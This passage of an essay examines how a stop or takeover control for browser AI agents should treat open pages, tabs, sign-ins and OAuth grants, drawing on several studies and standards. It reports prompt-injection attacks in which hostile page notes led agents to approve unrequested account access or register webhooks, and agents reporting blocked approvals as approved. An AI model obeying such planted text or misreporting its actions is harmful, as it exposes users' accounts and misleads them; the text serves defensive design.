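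Zou and colleagues also varied when the interruption came and concluded that stronger models handle late interruptions better than early ones, while weaker models handle them worse. Opus rose from 47% when the message came a fifth of the way through to 57% at four fifths, and DeepSeek fell from 30% to 24%. But Sonnet also got slightly worse, and the figures for Haiku are identical to DeepSeek's on every site at three of the four positions, which looks like a copying error. The pattern is plausible, since a late message leaves more old work on the page to correct, but it needs confirming.

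In one failed run from the study, an agent comparing walking and driving times to a university had already filled in the starting point when the user asked it to use a different one. The old address stayed in the "From" field, and the agent reported times for the wrong journey.

In the experiment, the user explained the change and left the page alone, but a user who takes over changes the page and may not explain anything. The agent then has less left to do, but it has to work out why the user made the change. For example, the user may have deleted a line from the claim because it was wrong, or because they wanted to enter it somewhere else.

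The agent could find this out more easily with a record of the user's actions. Huq and colleagues use a formal model in which the agent receives a history of the user's steps as well as its own, and each new action starts from a new screenshot. ChatGPT agent takes no screenshots during a takeover, which is sensible because the user may be typing a password. A screenshot taken after the handover could also expose a card number left visible. A reasonable compromise is to record nothing during the takeover, warn the user before the first new screenshot, and invite a one-line note about what has changed.

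Huq and colleagues sorted their 20 participants into four groups by how often and when they intervened, and by whether the agent acted again afterwards. One group intervened briefly and consistently handed control back. Another intervened rarely and late, and tended to finish the task themselves. For people in that group, a takeover is in effect a stop. It would be safer for the product to treat it as one after a while than to leave the task paused, when an accidental click on "Resume" could restart the agent.

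### When the page itself is the problem

The main objection to leaving pages alone is that the user inherits whatever is in them, and some of it may be dangerous.

After a stop that leaves the pages alone, a hostile page that has tricked the agent is still open and its scripts are still running. OpenAI described a monitor for Operator that examined the current screenshot and paused the agent if it detected suspicious activity. If the pause does nothing to the page, the user takes over the page that triggered the monitor. Code that the agent has run on a trustworthy site can be worse, because it can act there as the signed-in user.

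A form can also be dangerous without any hostile code. If the agent has entered the wrong payee and left the cursor in the last field, one press of Enter may send the money. The agent's mistakes look like the user's own entries, so someone who returns to tab A after lunch may submit a wrong cost code, thinking they typed it.

A page could also mislead the user directly. It could display "Payment not cancelled: sign in again to stop it", and a person who has just pressed stop in alarm is likely to believe it. Takeover may add to this risk because it gets people used to typing passwords whenever the agent hands them the browser. An attacker who steered the agent to a fake login page could rely on the agent's own takeover request to persuade the user to sign in. This is an inference from how the controls work, not a documented attack. A monitor that relies on screenshots presumably couldn't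 warn the user, since the agent takes none during a takeover.

Defenders of the view can reply that the user can still reload or close the page. This takes one key press, and the user knows whether anything on the page is worth saving. The reply works well for dangers the user can recognise, but not for a hidden script or an altered account number, because nothing prompts the user to reload.

The browser could supply that prompt without changing the page. After a stop, a panel outside the page could list the fields that the agent filled in, show any warning from a monitor, and offer a reload button. Existing records are less convenient or less complete. According to Google, Chrome's history marks the sites that Gemini visited, but it doesn't show what the agent typed. ChatGPT keeps the agent's screenshots in the conversation until the user deletes them, and a patient user could look through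 them. I expect that a proper list of the agent's changes would make the case for leaving pages alone much stronger, at least where nobody suspects an attack.

### Three tabs left as they are

In the running example, the view works best for tab A, where the user can correct the agent's entries and submit the claim. Tab B needs even less work, because the user can read the draft and then finish, send or delete it.

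In tab C, the user can wait for the shop's reply but has to know not to press "Pay" again in the meantime. A takeover is riskier than a stop here because, if the user gives the task back before the reply arrives, the agent may see the "Pay" button still on the page, find no record that its first click worked, and press it again. The product should tell the agent that a payment may already be under way, or refuse to resume until the user has confirmed what happened.

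This view doesn't help with the mailbox, because it relies on the user being able to see what the agent has done, and the grant isn't visible in any of the three tabs.

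## The view that a stop should put the pages back

On this view, a stop should by default take the browser back to a page the user trusts, because leaving the pages alone works only if the user can see what the agent did to them. After a prompt injection, or just a run of misplaced clicks, the user doesn't know which fields, settings and scripts the agent has touched, and checking them all could take longer than starting again from a trusted page.

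Nobody seems to defend putting the pages back as a policy for browser agents, but developers have built three methods that such a policy could use. A stop could reload the page, reverse the agent's actions one by one, or discard the whole browser, in order from mildest to most forceful.

### How much users know about the agent's changes

The best evidence for the doubt is the user study of TaskVM, the research prototype with the stop counter. Yang and colleagues had 37 people supervise an agent across several simulated applications. Each person used both a chat window beside a view of the screen and TaskVM's panel, which lists the values the task should change and those it should protect. In some trials, participants rated their confidence and then answered three questions about the state of the task, such as which changes had already taken effect.

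People were about equally confident with the chat window (71% on average) and the panel (70%), but they got all three answers right 45% of the time with the chat window and 57% with the panel. Each interface had only about 20 scored responses, too few to show that the panel helps. People overestimated their knowledge with both, though, and a typical browser agent's side panel is much more like the chat window than the panel tested here.

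Those participants were dealing with ordinary mishaps. An attacker would pick changes that aren't visible on the open page, such as a forwarding rule in the mail settings, two pages away from the draft in tab B. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well agents restore a disturbed computer, gives the example of a hidden configuration file that changes while the screenshot stays the same.

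Restoring pages by default also means the user doesn't have to remember to do it. Someone who has just watched an agent open their bank's website may not think to reload the page.

### What a reload clears

*Navigation and session history*, part of WHATWG's HTML standard, defines reloading as a new request for the address in the tab. The browser sends the request with the user's cookies, builds a new document from the response, and discards the old document along with everything that existed only in it.

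| What the agent or page left behind | After a reload |
|---|---|
| Injected scripts, running timers | Gone |
| Unsaved text | Usually gone, though some browsers refill form fields |
| Cookies, and so sign-in sessions | Still there |
| Local storage (data a site keeps in the browser) | Still there |
| Service workers | Still there, and able to supply the reloaded page |
| Drafts and records on the server | Still there, including the agent's changes |
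| Requests already on their way | The server may still act on them |

If the agent has changed a setting in local storage, the new page will read the changed setting when it loads.

A service worker is a script that a site installs in the browser to handle its pages' network requests, mostly so that the site works offline. Under the standard, a reload started from the browser's own controls still goes through any worker registered for that address. If a hostile site has installed one, the reloaded page may come from the worker instead of the server. An attacker would find it harder to plant a worker on a trustworthy site, because browsers accept one only from a script file on the site itself.

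Browsers also let a page mark a small request to continue after the page has closed. Sites mostly use this feature for analytics.

A reload may fail to replace the page. If the server answers with status 204 ("no content"), then under the standard the browser has no new document to load and stays on the current one. A hostile site could answer every reload this way and keep its scripts running. The page's own code can also sometimes cancel a reload before it begins. A stop that relies on reloading should check that a new document has arrived, and close the tab if it hasn't.

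The reload also has to come after the detach, because the Chrome DevTools Protocol has a command that runs a chosen script every time a page loads.

### Warnings, refilled forms and second payments

According to MDN's *BeforeUnloadEvent*, a page can make the browser show a confirmation dialog when the user tries to close or reload it. Many people will expect this warning before the browser discards their text, but the site's developer has to add it, and MDN's *Window* reference recommends doing so only while the page has unsaved changes. Web Platform DX's *Beforeunload* lists the feature as missing from Safari on iOS, and a developer confirmed on WebKit Bugzilla in December 2024 that refreshing a page in that browser doesn't trigger it. Tab A therefore has this protection only if the expense system's developer added it.

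The same dialog can interfere with a stop, because a hostile page can trigger it too, and the old page and its scripts remain until the user answers. A user in a hurry may well choose to stay on the page. If a monitor has flagged the page, the stop should skip the dialog. Otherwise it should show its own prompt, explaining what the agent did and what the user would lose.

Some browsers put the text back after a reload. WHATWG's *Living Standard* (2024) allows a browser to save the values of form fields with a history entry, and leaves the details to the browser. A Firefox bug report, Bugzilla's *form input state (including disabled state and other properties) are cached*, describes fields that keep their contents across a reload. In such a browser, reloading tab A could bring back both halves of the claim, including the agent's wrong cost code. The user would keep their work, but would be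 wrong to think the form was clean.

Reloading can also submit a form twice. If the page in the tab is the response to a submitted form, the browser may have stored the form's contents and, under the standard, it sends them again on reload. Browsers normally ask the user to confirm first. A stop control that reloads pages by command would need to keep that confirmation step or, better, never resend a form.

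In tab C, the effect of a reload depends on whether the shop has replied. Before the reply, the tab still shows the payment page. Reloading it makes the browser stop waiting for the reply and may show a new "Pay" button to a user who doesn't know whether the first click worked. After the reply, the tab may show a confirmation page that came from a submitted form, and reloading it could submit the payment again. Many shops detect duplicate payments, but designers of a stop control can't assume that every shop does.

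One commenter on the Firefox bug ran into a milder form of the first problem. A search site disabled its submit button whenever someone submitted the form. When the commenter reloaded the page before the search had finished, Firefox restored the button as disabled, which made the form unusable. This is a nuisance on a search page, but on a payment page it would be safer to leave the button disabled, because a second click could submit the payment again.

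Tab B is the hardest to predict. A reload loses the draft unless the mail service saves drafts on its server. If it does, the reload brings back the last saved version, which may include half a sentence from the agent.

A reload therefore works best on a page where the user has typed nothing and no request is pending, such as a hostile article that the agent was reading. None of the three tabs is such a page.

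### Reversing the agent's actions

The browser's Back button is the simplest way to return to an earlier page. If the agent has followed a link out of tab A, Back may restore the half-finished claim from memory, including its text, or it may fetch the page again. The HTML standard lets browsers decide when to drop an old page from memory. According to MDN, browsers won't keep a page in the cache for Back and Forward if it listens for the leave-page warning. Back is therefore least dependable for the pages most likely to hold unsaved text.

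Back also can't reverse a change that the agent made within a page or on a server. For this, TaskVM keeps a record of the actions it has carried out and sorts them by how far they can be undone:

- *Reversible.* An ordinary action in the interface undoes it completely. If the agent ticked a box in an unsubmitted form, another click unticks it.
- *Compensatable.* A compensating action is available, as when a cancellation message follows a mistaken announcement.
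- *Irreversible.* No action restores the old state. Yang and colleagues give the deletion of an account archive and a completed payment as examples.

When the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM plans it from this record alone, previews the steps it would restore, and flags any effect it can't counteract. It then carries out the plan by clicking and typing in the applications. If a step is irreversible, TaskVM explicitly signals this and locks the item in the panel, with a badge giving the reason.

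The signal may be the most useful part for a stop control. Someone who presses "undo everything" and sees the page return to normal will assume the payment has been reversed too. Yang and colleagues also say that compensating actions can have side effects of their own and leave traces in other systems. For example, sending a second message to correct an announcement leaves coworkers who read the first one with two messages.

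In tab A, TaskVM's method could clear the fields the agent filled and keep the ones the user filled, which a reload can't do. But this works only if the record includes what each field held before the agent changed it. If the agent typed over the user's description of a taxi ride, clearing the field removes the agent's words without restoring the user's. Tab B needs a more detailed record, because the user and the agent may have written in the same box, and the user may have since rearranged the agent's sentences.

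TaskVM's scheme classifies the payment in tab C as irreversible, which seems too simple. If the shop allows cancellation for an hour, the payment is compensatable during that hour. The category depends on the site and the time elapsed, so a label attached when the agent clicks "Pay" may be wrong by the time the user presses stop. TaskVM's record also isn't enough to establish whether the payment went through, so someone should check that the order exists before a rollback tries to cancel it.

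Of the three methods, only rollback could end the outside application's access to the mailbox, because the agent can withdraw that access as a compensating action. It would have to open the mail service's settings and remove the application there.

### How well TaskVM's rollback worked

In TaskVM's 36-task benchmark, the check for restoring an earlier state applied to six of the system's trials, and it passed four. Two ordinary agents built on the same model, GPT-5.6, failed every trial where the check applied, three for one and five for the other. The comparison mostly confirms that TaskVM has a rollback command and the other two don't. TaskVM's two failures in six trials are more useful to a designer than the comparison. They occurred in simulated applications that the team had set up itself.

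A separate set of stress tests points the same way. TaskVM passed 17 of 18 harder variants with conflicting edits, changed goals and interruptions. The remaining one was a rollback, which failed because the confirming action and a signing window got out of step. Yang and colleagues list the fault as unresolved. (They ran these tests during development, so the 17 passes count for less than a fresh test would.)

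Participants in the user study did want rollback. With TaskVM, 11 of the 37 used it, 17 times in all, while with the chat window two used it, four times in all. Thirteen of the 17 uses with TaskVM were outside the two tasks whose script called for an undo. But the participants were watching recorded runs that branched at set points, so the study measured demand for rollback and did not test whether it would have repaired a live page. When 14 of the participants returned to try TaskVM with a live model, two asked for it to save checkpoints automatically before steps that were likely to fail.

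TaskVM checks the result of an action by giving fresh screenshots to a separate model call. This catches an agent that claims success too early, but it covers only what appears on the screen, as Yang and colleagues admit. A booking page that shows the new date, for example, doesn't prove that the airline has processed a refund.

### Asking an agent to repair what it disturbed

This kind of rollback is awkward for a stop control because the user has just told the agent to stop, and the repair consists of more clicks, chosen or carried out with the help of a model. How well models make these repairs matters a great deal, and Bang and colleagues measured it.

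The researchers began with tasks that an agent had completed, mostly in desktop applications. They replayed the agent's actions three times and kept only the runs that succeeded every time, so that later failures wouldn't come from an unstable environment. They then returned to a point partway through each run and had a copy of the same model deliberately go wrong, usually for one action in the short version of the test and for up to five in the long version. The agent then had a limited number of steps to continue from the disturbed state.

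To judge the result, the researchers replayed the rest of the original run, which could reveal changes that don't show on the screen. They counted a recovery only if the replay completed the task and the recovered screen matched the original almost exactly. When this double check disagreed with a check of the screen alone, human judges sided with the double check 63% of the time.

Agents that received no instruction to go back rarely did so:

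| Model | Restored the earlier state within 2 steps | Within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Three of the five models did worse when they were allowed more steps. This is because the agents still had the original task, and an agent that keeps working after a mistake moves further from the earlier state with every step, even if it eventually finishes the job. So some of the results in the table reflect a different aim, finishing the task, rather than a lack of skill at restoring the earlier state.

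The second experiment is closer to a rollback button. The researchers told the agent to return to the earlier state and showed it a screenshot of that state. Success rose by about 18 percentage points on average across Linux and Windows, and the general-purpose models accounted for most of the gain. EvoCUA, whose developers had trained it heavily on completing tasks, barely improved. No model restored the earlier state in every case, although most of the short tests required undoing only a single action.

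Bang and colleagues also let agents use recovery while working on whole tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8% and Qwen3.5 from 38.8% to 41.6%, while UI-TARS fell from 17.3% to 15.7% and EvoCUA from 54.9% to 51.6%. With two runs per setting, differences of this size could be chance. The explanation for the losses is still convincing, because in the logs, agents acted as if a failed restoration had worked. One agent scrolled to look for a font in a menu that was no longer visible, with a terminal window now covering the screen.

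A user who sees a message that the page is back to normal could make the same mistake and carry on with the expense claim as if the message were true.

Web pages are a small part of this evidence. In the larger benchmark, 13% of the original tasks were web tasks, and for the two strongest models Chrome accounted for less than 5% of the recovery cases. Web pages have some recovery aids that desktop programs lack, such as the Back button, but more of their state is stored on servers, out of reach. Newer models probably do better, but the strict test that Bang and colleagues used has no equivalent on a live site, because testing whether a payment page has returned to its earlier state by pressing "Pay" could make a real payment.

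Rollback is even riskier after a prompt injection, since the hostile text may still be on the page when the agent returns to repair it. A stop should therefore never start a rollback automatically. It should first end the run and raise the stop counter. The user can then preview the repair and approve it as a new run, limited to the steps on the list. For a shared document, the site's own version history will often restore the content better, without a model choosing the clicks.

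### Throwing the browser away

If the agent has a browser to itself, the most forceful method is to destroy that browser at the stop and start the next run in a new one, without working out what has changed.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out remote browsers for this purpose and calls each one a session. A developer starts a session, connects an automation library such as Playwright to it over the network, and stops it at the end. According to AWS's *stop_browser_session*, the stop command ends the browser and releases its resources. Nobody can restart that browser, so the developer has to create another. A program can attach an identifying token to the command, and if it repeats the command with the same token, AWS ignores the repeat without reporting an error. This is sensible for any stop command, because a program that gets no answer can safely send it again.

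AWS says the reason for stopping is to release resources and avoid charges, so this isn't a safety feature by design. But it does what people who favor restoring pages want. It removes all the injected scripts, timers, altered local storage and hostile service workers on that machine at once, without the user needing to know they were there.

The command can't be undone. If the three tabs were in a browser of this kind, the stop would destroy both halves of the expense claim, any part of the email that the mail service hadn't saved, and the page that was waiting for the shop's reply. The payment would continue, and the outside application would still have access to the mailbox.

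AWS's *Managing Browser Sessions* describes separate connections for automation and for a live view, and a developer can disable the automation connection while the browser keeps running. AWS suggests doing this while a person types a password that the agent shouldn't see. A stop could start the same way, by disconnecting the agent, then let the user copy out their text and read the shop's reply in the live view, and destroy the browser when they've finished. A time limit would be wise, since a forgotten browser stays signed in.

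Disposability is also easy to lose by accident. Signing in to every site at the start of every run is tedious, so developers have good reason to save the browser's profile and load it for the next run. A saved profile typically contains cookies and local storage, and may contain service workers. If the program saves the profile at the end of a run, anything planted in it during that run comes back, and the new browser is only about as clean as a reloaded page. It would be safer to save the profile once, after the user signs in and before the agent starts, and to begin each run from that copy. After an attack, even this copy could be risky to reuse, because the attacker may have taken the cookies in it.

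### Closing the agent's tabs and keeping the user's

When an agent works in the user's own Chrome, users would not accept a stop that discarded the whole browser. But some of the tabs may be there only because the agent opened them.

Zapvol's *Session Model* describes a design that uses this. Zapvol is a small vendor, so its documentation is evidence of what one developer has designed, not of common practice. Its extension lets an agent work on pages where the user is signed in. By default, tabs the agent opens go into a separate window, which is minimized so that it doesn't disturb the user. The agent can also act on tabs the user already had open.

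When the user stops the agent on a tab, the extension detaches the debugger and rejects any unfinished actions there. If the agent owned the tab, the extension closes it, and it removes the separate window after the last such tab closes. The cleanup doesn't close tabs that belong to the user. A red "Stop all" button runs the cleanup for every tab without asking for confirmation, and clicking Cancel on Chrome's warning bar leads to the same cleanup for a tab.

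Closing the tabs that the agent opened is an attractive default. A tab opened for the agent's own research rarely contains anything the user would miss, and closing it ends its scripts more reliably than reloading it, because the site gets no chance to respond. According to Zapvol, abandoned minimized tabs would pile up without this cleanup.

However, who opened a tab is only a rough guide to whose work is in it. If the agent opened tab C to make the purchase, the tab is agent-owned, but closing it would take away the user's best chance of seeing whether the payment went through. In Zapvol's design the tab would be in a minimized window, so the user might never have known there was a reply to wait for. The same cleanup also runs when the user locks the screen or after 30 minutes without input to the machine, so someone who locked their laptop while the agent was checking out could come back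 to a closed tab and not know whether they had been charged.

Ownership of a tab can also change during a run. The user may take over an agent's tab and type half a page of text into it. The agent may also have moved one of the user's tabs to a different site, in which case leaving the tab open preserves the user's page only as an entry in the tab's history. Anthropic's tab group has the same problem, because the user can drag their own tabs into it.

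A better rule would close a tab only if the agent opened it, the user has typed nothing in it, and no submitted form or payment is waiting for a reply. A browser can check the first two conditions. It can only infer the third from open network requests, so it should keep the tab if the answer is unclear. A list of the addresses of closed tabs would also let the user at least see where the agent had been. Entries in Zapvol's log give only the site, the reason for the stop and the number of actions. They don't record what the agent changed, so neither a user nor a rollback could use the log to undo those changes.

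Closing an agent-owned tab is also a much weaker measure than destroying a disposable browser, because the tab shared its cookies and local storage with the rest of the user's Chrome. If the agent signed in to a site in that minimized window, the user's own tabs are signed in too, and will stay signed in until something ends the session.

### Destroyed work and repeated actions

The obvious objection to restoring pages is that it can do the kind of damage people press stop to prevent. It can erase the part of a claim that the user filled in, or pay a shop a second time. This happens in ordinary cases, where there is no attack and the user only wants to correct the agent.

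Defenders can answer much of this by changing how the stop restores a page. Before it reloads or closes anything, it could copy the text out of the form fields and show it in a panel outside the page. Plain text there can't run scripts or submit itself. For tab A, the panel could mark which entries the agent had typed, and the user would paste back the ones they wanted. The copy should leave out passwords and card numbers. It would also miss some things people care about, such as an attached receipt or their place in a six-page form.

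Instead of reloading the page, the browser could freeze the old tab and open the address again in a new one. Browsers already freeze background tabs to save power. A frozen page runs no scripts but still holds its text, so the user could compare the two versions and choose one. This wouldn't work for tab C, where the page has to keep running to show the shop's reply.

To avoid repeating an action, a stop should never resend a submitted form or change a tab where a payment or other submission is pending. If the user needs a page they can trust, the stop can open the shop's list of orders in a new tab, using the shop's address directly rather than a link on the suspect page. The list is also better evidence of whether the order went through than the payment page, because it comes from the shop's own records.

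These changes answer most of the objection to reloading and closing tabs. They answer less of the objection to rollback, because every repair is another action on the user's accounts and the evidence that agents can make such repairs well is poor. Even with the changes, restoring is not a good default for the user's own tabs. The user would have to paste a claim back together field by field, with no benefit if the stop was an ordinary correction. Automatic restoring makes most sense where the user has no work to lose, or where a monitor has flagged the page as possibly hostile. In tabs A and B, without such a warning, the stop should offer a clean copy and leave the original in place until the user decides.

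## The view that a stop should end the agent's access to accounts

Even if a stop detaches the agent and reloads or closes every tab, the user's sign-ins and the mailbox grant will still be valid. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), which covers software agents in general, recommends revoking access when a workflow is cancelled, as well as when credentials leak or a prompt injection is detected.

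Supporters of this view argue that closing the control channel blocks only one route to an account, while a valid credential works from anywhere. An attacker who has copied a cookie, or an outside application that holds a token for the mailbox, can still use the account without the agent. The user can't see this access on any page and will reasonably believe that pressing stop ended it.

How convincing this is depends on who holds the credential after the stop. An agent in the user's own Chrome normally works through the control channel and never needs a copy of the cookie. Once the agent is detached, the cookie is again just a file in the user's browser. An agent that can read cookies over a debugging connection is an exception. In a remote browser, the cookie stays on the provider's machine, ready for the next run. A grant is worse, because it gives a credential to a third party whose computers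 neither the user nor the browser controls.

### Four operations that people call revocation

Most consent pages follow a standard called OAuth 2.0. When the user approves one, the service issues *tokens* under the new grant. These are strings that the application presents instead of the user's password. An access token gives the application access to the mailbox, often for about an hour. A refresh token lets it fetch new access tokens without asking the user again.

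| Operation | Who can do it | How long it takes | What stays valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a cookie in the browser | The user, or a program that controls the browser's data | No time | The session at the website, for anyone with a copy of the cookie; all tokens and grants |
| Ending the sign-in session at the website | The user, by signing out; the website | Usually no time at that website, longer if it has to notify others | Tokens that applications already hold, and their grants |
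| Revoking a token | The application that holds it; the service that issued it | Seconds to minutes, or until the token expires | Sometimes other tokens from the same grant, and the grant itself |
| Withdrawing a grant | The user, in the service's settings; the service | Little time for the grant, longer for access tokens | Possibly unexpired access tokens; whatever the application has copied |

Deleting the cookie is the easiest step for a stop control to take, but it achieves the least. OWASP's *Testing for logout functionality*, part of a widely used guide to web security, describes sites that give the browser a new cookie value at sign-out but leave the old session active on the server. Anyone who restores the old value is signed in again. An older OWASP page, *Logout and Account Expiry Testing Aoc*, calls clearing the cookie "a nice touch" and treats ending the session on the server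 as the part that matters. A stop control that does both has to sign out first, because the browser needs the cookie to identify the session to the website.

People often sign in to many services through one identity provider, such as their employer's Microsoft account. Signing out of the provider doesn't necessarily end the sessions at the other services. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a "session revoked" message that one service can send to another for this purpose. The message can identify a single session, or it can apply to every session that matches certain properties, such as the user and the device. If a stop sent a message that named the user and the laptop, it would end the user's own sessions there along with the agent's.

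The message also only notifies the receiving service, which still has to end its own session. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for products that exchange these messages, but they don't have to support every use case in it.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), usually cited as RFC 7009, is the standard for revoking tokens. The application identifies itself and sends the token to the service's revocation address. The service checks that it issued the token to that application, invalidates it, and confirms. If the service responds that it is temporarily unavailable, the application must assume that the token still exists and can try again later.

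So the request has to come from the outside application that holds the token. A stop button in Chrome doesn't have that token, and the service would refuse a request from anyone else. One of Lodderstedt and colleagues' aims was to avoid leaving a valid grant that the user doesn't know about, which is the problem in the mailbox. But they intended the procedure for well-behaved applications, for example when a user logs out of one or uninstalls it, and an application that got its access through a trick has no reason to cooperate.

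The effect also depends on which token the application gives up. Under the standard, services must be able to revoke refresh tokens and should be able to revoke access tokens. Revoking a refresh token should also end the access tokens from the same grant, if the service supports this. When an access token is revoked, the service may choose whether to revoke the refresh token too, so the application may be able to fetch another access token immediately.

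The user can withdraw the agent's grant in the service's settings. According to Google's *Revoke ID tokens*, which concerns Google's sign-in for other websites, the user then has to consent again on the next visit. Signing out does not have the same effect because, as *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) explains, an application uses the browser's sign-in session only to get its first approval. After that, the refresh token's lifetime is separate from the session's.

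### How long a revoked token keeps working

RFC 7009 requires a service to invalidate a token immediately, but notes that the change may reach some servers later than others. Caching is one cause of this delay. PubNub's *Why does revoking access not work immediately* explains that the messaging company's servers cache valid tokens for 60 seconds, so a revoked token may work for up to a minute.

Self-contained tokens cause much longer delays. Each token carries its own expiry time and permissions under a digital signature. The mail server can check the token without contacting the service that issued it, so the check does not show whether the token has been revoked. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes revocation as extremely hard or even impossible if the receiver checks tokens entirely offline.

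Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, issues self-contained tokens. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), which accompanies a white paper by the security company ERNW, describes an administrator who disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens. An access token that an attacker already holds can still work for up to 90 minutes. Entra doesn't offer the RFC 7009 procedure.

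Microsoft's remedy is to have Entra notify services such as Exchange and Teams when something serious happens to an account. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* promises a response in near real time but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. ERNW measured the delay by sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused it:

- SharePoint and Teams mostly refused the token within 10 to 40 seconds.
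- Exchange, which handles mail, often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator had explicitly revoked the user's tokens.
- Microsoft Graph, the interface through which applications reach many Microsoft services, took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event.

These figures are only a rough guide because they rest on three measurements for each combination of service and event. The gaps in coverage are a bigger concern. Of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect, 33 supported the notifications, and an application using those services can still ask for an ordinary token that the notifications don't cover.

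Microsoft also lets tokens last up to 28 hours, instead of the usual hour, where the notifications apply. It argues that this doesn't weaken security because events now end access. Insinuator objects that this is true only if coverage is complete and revocation is instant, and the tests found neither. Only 7 of the 33 services issued the longer tokens, so the objection applies to a minority of an already small group.

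The notifications may not help a user who withdraws only one application's access. Microsoft's list of the events that trigger them includes an account being disabled, a password being changed and an administrator revoking all the user's refresh tokens, but not a user withdrawing access from a single application. It is safest to assume that the application's current access token will work until it expires.

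Disabling the whole account would trigger a notification, but it is a poor way to stop an agent because it is slow to reverse. According to Microsoft, if an administrator re-enables an account right after disabling it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognize the account as enabled, and Exchange typically takes 35 to 40.

### Where OpenAI and Okta put the sign-out

OpenAI has offered users a way to end an agent's sign-ins since it launched Operator in January 2025. One click in Operator's privacy settings deleted all browsing data and logged the user out of every site in the remote browser. Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, kept cookies between runs. OpenAI advised users to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive work and to review the permissions of connected apps regularly. The company has since withdrawn both products and directs users to the cloud browser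 in ChatGPT Work.

At first, ChatGPT's cloud browser had no account access for a stop to end. According to the July 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser was limited to public pages. It didn't accept credentials or make payments, and a task stopped if a site required a sign-in. The browser could save cookies, but they didn't give it signed-in access to anything.

OpenAI added sign-ins to ChatGPT's cloud browser on August 25, 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, published the next day. The user types the password into a secure form, which sends it straight to the remote browser without showing it to the model. The current edition of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* states that the sign-in "will persist for future tasks until it expires". In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud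 Browser Feature*, the reviewer signed in to two sites from an iPhone and could then use both from a Mac.

To end a sign-in, the user opens the cloud browser's settings and clears the cookies for one site or all of them. According to OpenAI, clearing a site's data signs the user out of it, but OpenAI doesn't say on the help page whether this also ends the session on the website's server. If clearing the data only deletes the cookie, a copy of that cookie elsewhere would still work.

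On the same page, OpenAI tells users to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site, but describes clearing the data as a separate step. Stopping a task therefore does not end the agent's access to accounts by default. This is understandable, because a stop that cleared every sign-in would make the user type passwords and security codes again after each small correction. Still, the stop control could offer a "sign out of these sites" option for the sites the agent used, so that an alarmed user would not have to search the settings.

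Okta, which manages sign-ins for companies, describes a more thorough procedure in *Understanding the Okta for AI Agents Kill Switch*. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them.

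As of June 2026, nothing triggered this automatically, though automatic triggers were on Okta's product plan. Okta told customers who wanted a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the person on duty. Despite its name, the "kill switch" takes four steps, and an administrator who completes three but forgets the fourth leaves the agent with working access, possibly for an hour or more.

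### How a grant outlasts the run that created it

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested how readily a browser agent creates a grant that its user never asked for. The agents ran Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 on browser-use, an open-source framework, and worked on test websites that treated them as the signed-in user.

In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete the pending setup tasks in a guide. A short note on each page presented an extra step as part of the work. The step was either to approve an outside application's access to the account or to register a *webhook*, an address where the service would send the account's billing events from then on.

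Without a defense, the agents took the unauthorized step in all 73 attack runs (53 approvals and 20 registrations). When a harmless note replaced the hostile one, they took it in none of 92 runs.

Hossen then tried two defenses. The first was an instruction telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorize a grant. The model still approved the access in 7 of 10 runs. On another version of the pages, which labeled the parties and used the standard vocabulary of consent screens, the same instruction reduced approvals to 1 in 10 runs. A developer who tested only on those pages would have thought the problem nearly solved.

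The second defense was a check at the service that compared each request with a list of what was named in the user's task. Hossen fixed the list before the agent started, so no page could change it. The agents still followed the hostile note and sent the request in all 70 runs, often more than once, but the service rejected every request. The action went through in all 73 control runs where the grant or the address was named in the task.

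The 73 out of 73 result doesn't estimate how often this happens on real websites, because Hossen used one note per scenario and the test service asked for no password or second confirmation at the approval step. In a smaller test on the labeled pages, GPT-5.4 approved the access in 4 of 10 runs, and it never did so when the note was less direct and in small print. The check's perfect score also depends on the service having received a correct list, which ordinary websites have no way to receive. But the experiment makes the consent page in the running example realistic, including the agent's reporting the approval as useful work.

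Hossen's server recorded the approvals but issued no tokens. At a real service, the application would then collect its tokens on its own server, which would request mail directly from the mail service without going through the user's browser. Ending the run, detaching the agent, closing the tabs and clearing the cookies would not stop those requests.

The agent's summary of the run is also a bad guide to which access needs withdrawing. In two of the 53 runs where the service blocked an approval, the agent reported that the access had been approved. In 49 others, it recommended approving the access as a next step. Someone who pressed stop and then read the agent's last message might create the grant that the service had refused. A stop panel should take its list of new grants from the browser's record of consent pages or from the service itself, rather than from the agent's summary.

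### Signing the user out along with the agent

The main objection to this view is that an agent working in the user's own browser shares the user's sign-in session at each site. Because both use the same cookie, the website can't end the agent's access without also ending the user's.

If the stop signs the user out of the expense system, tab A will still show the half-finished claim, but pressing "Submit" may lead to a login page and lose the text. If it signs the user out of the mail service, the service can no longer save the draft in tab B. If it signs the user out of the shop, they have to sign in again to find out whether the payment in tab C went through. Some sites keep a form's contents through a new sign-in, but users can't count on it. Signing out everywhere would also sign the user out on their phone, where the agent was never active.

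The user would usually gain little in exchange, because a detached agent can't use a cookie that never left Chrome. The objection therefore holds when the user stops the agent to make an ordinary correction.

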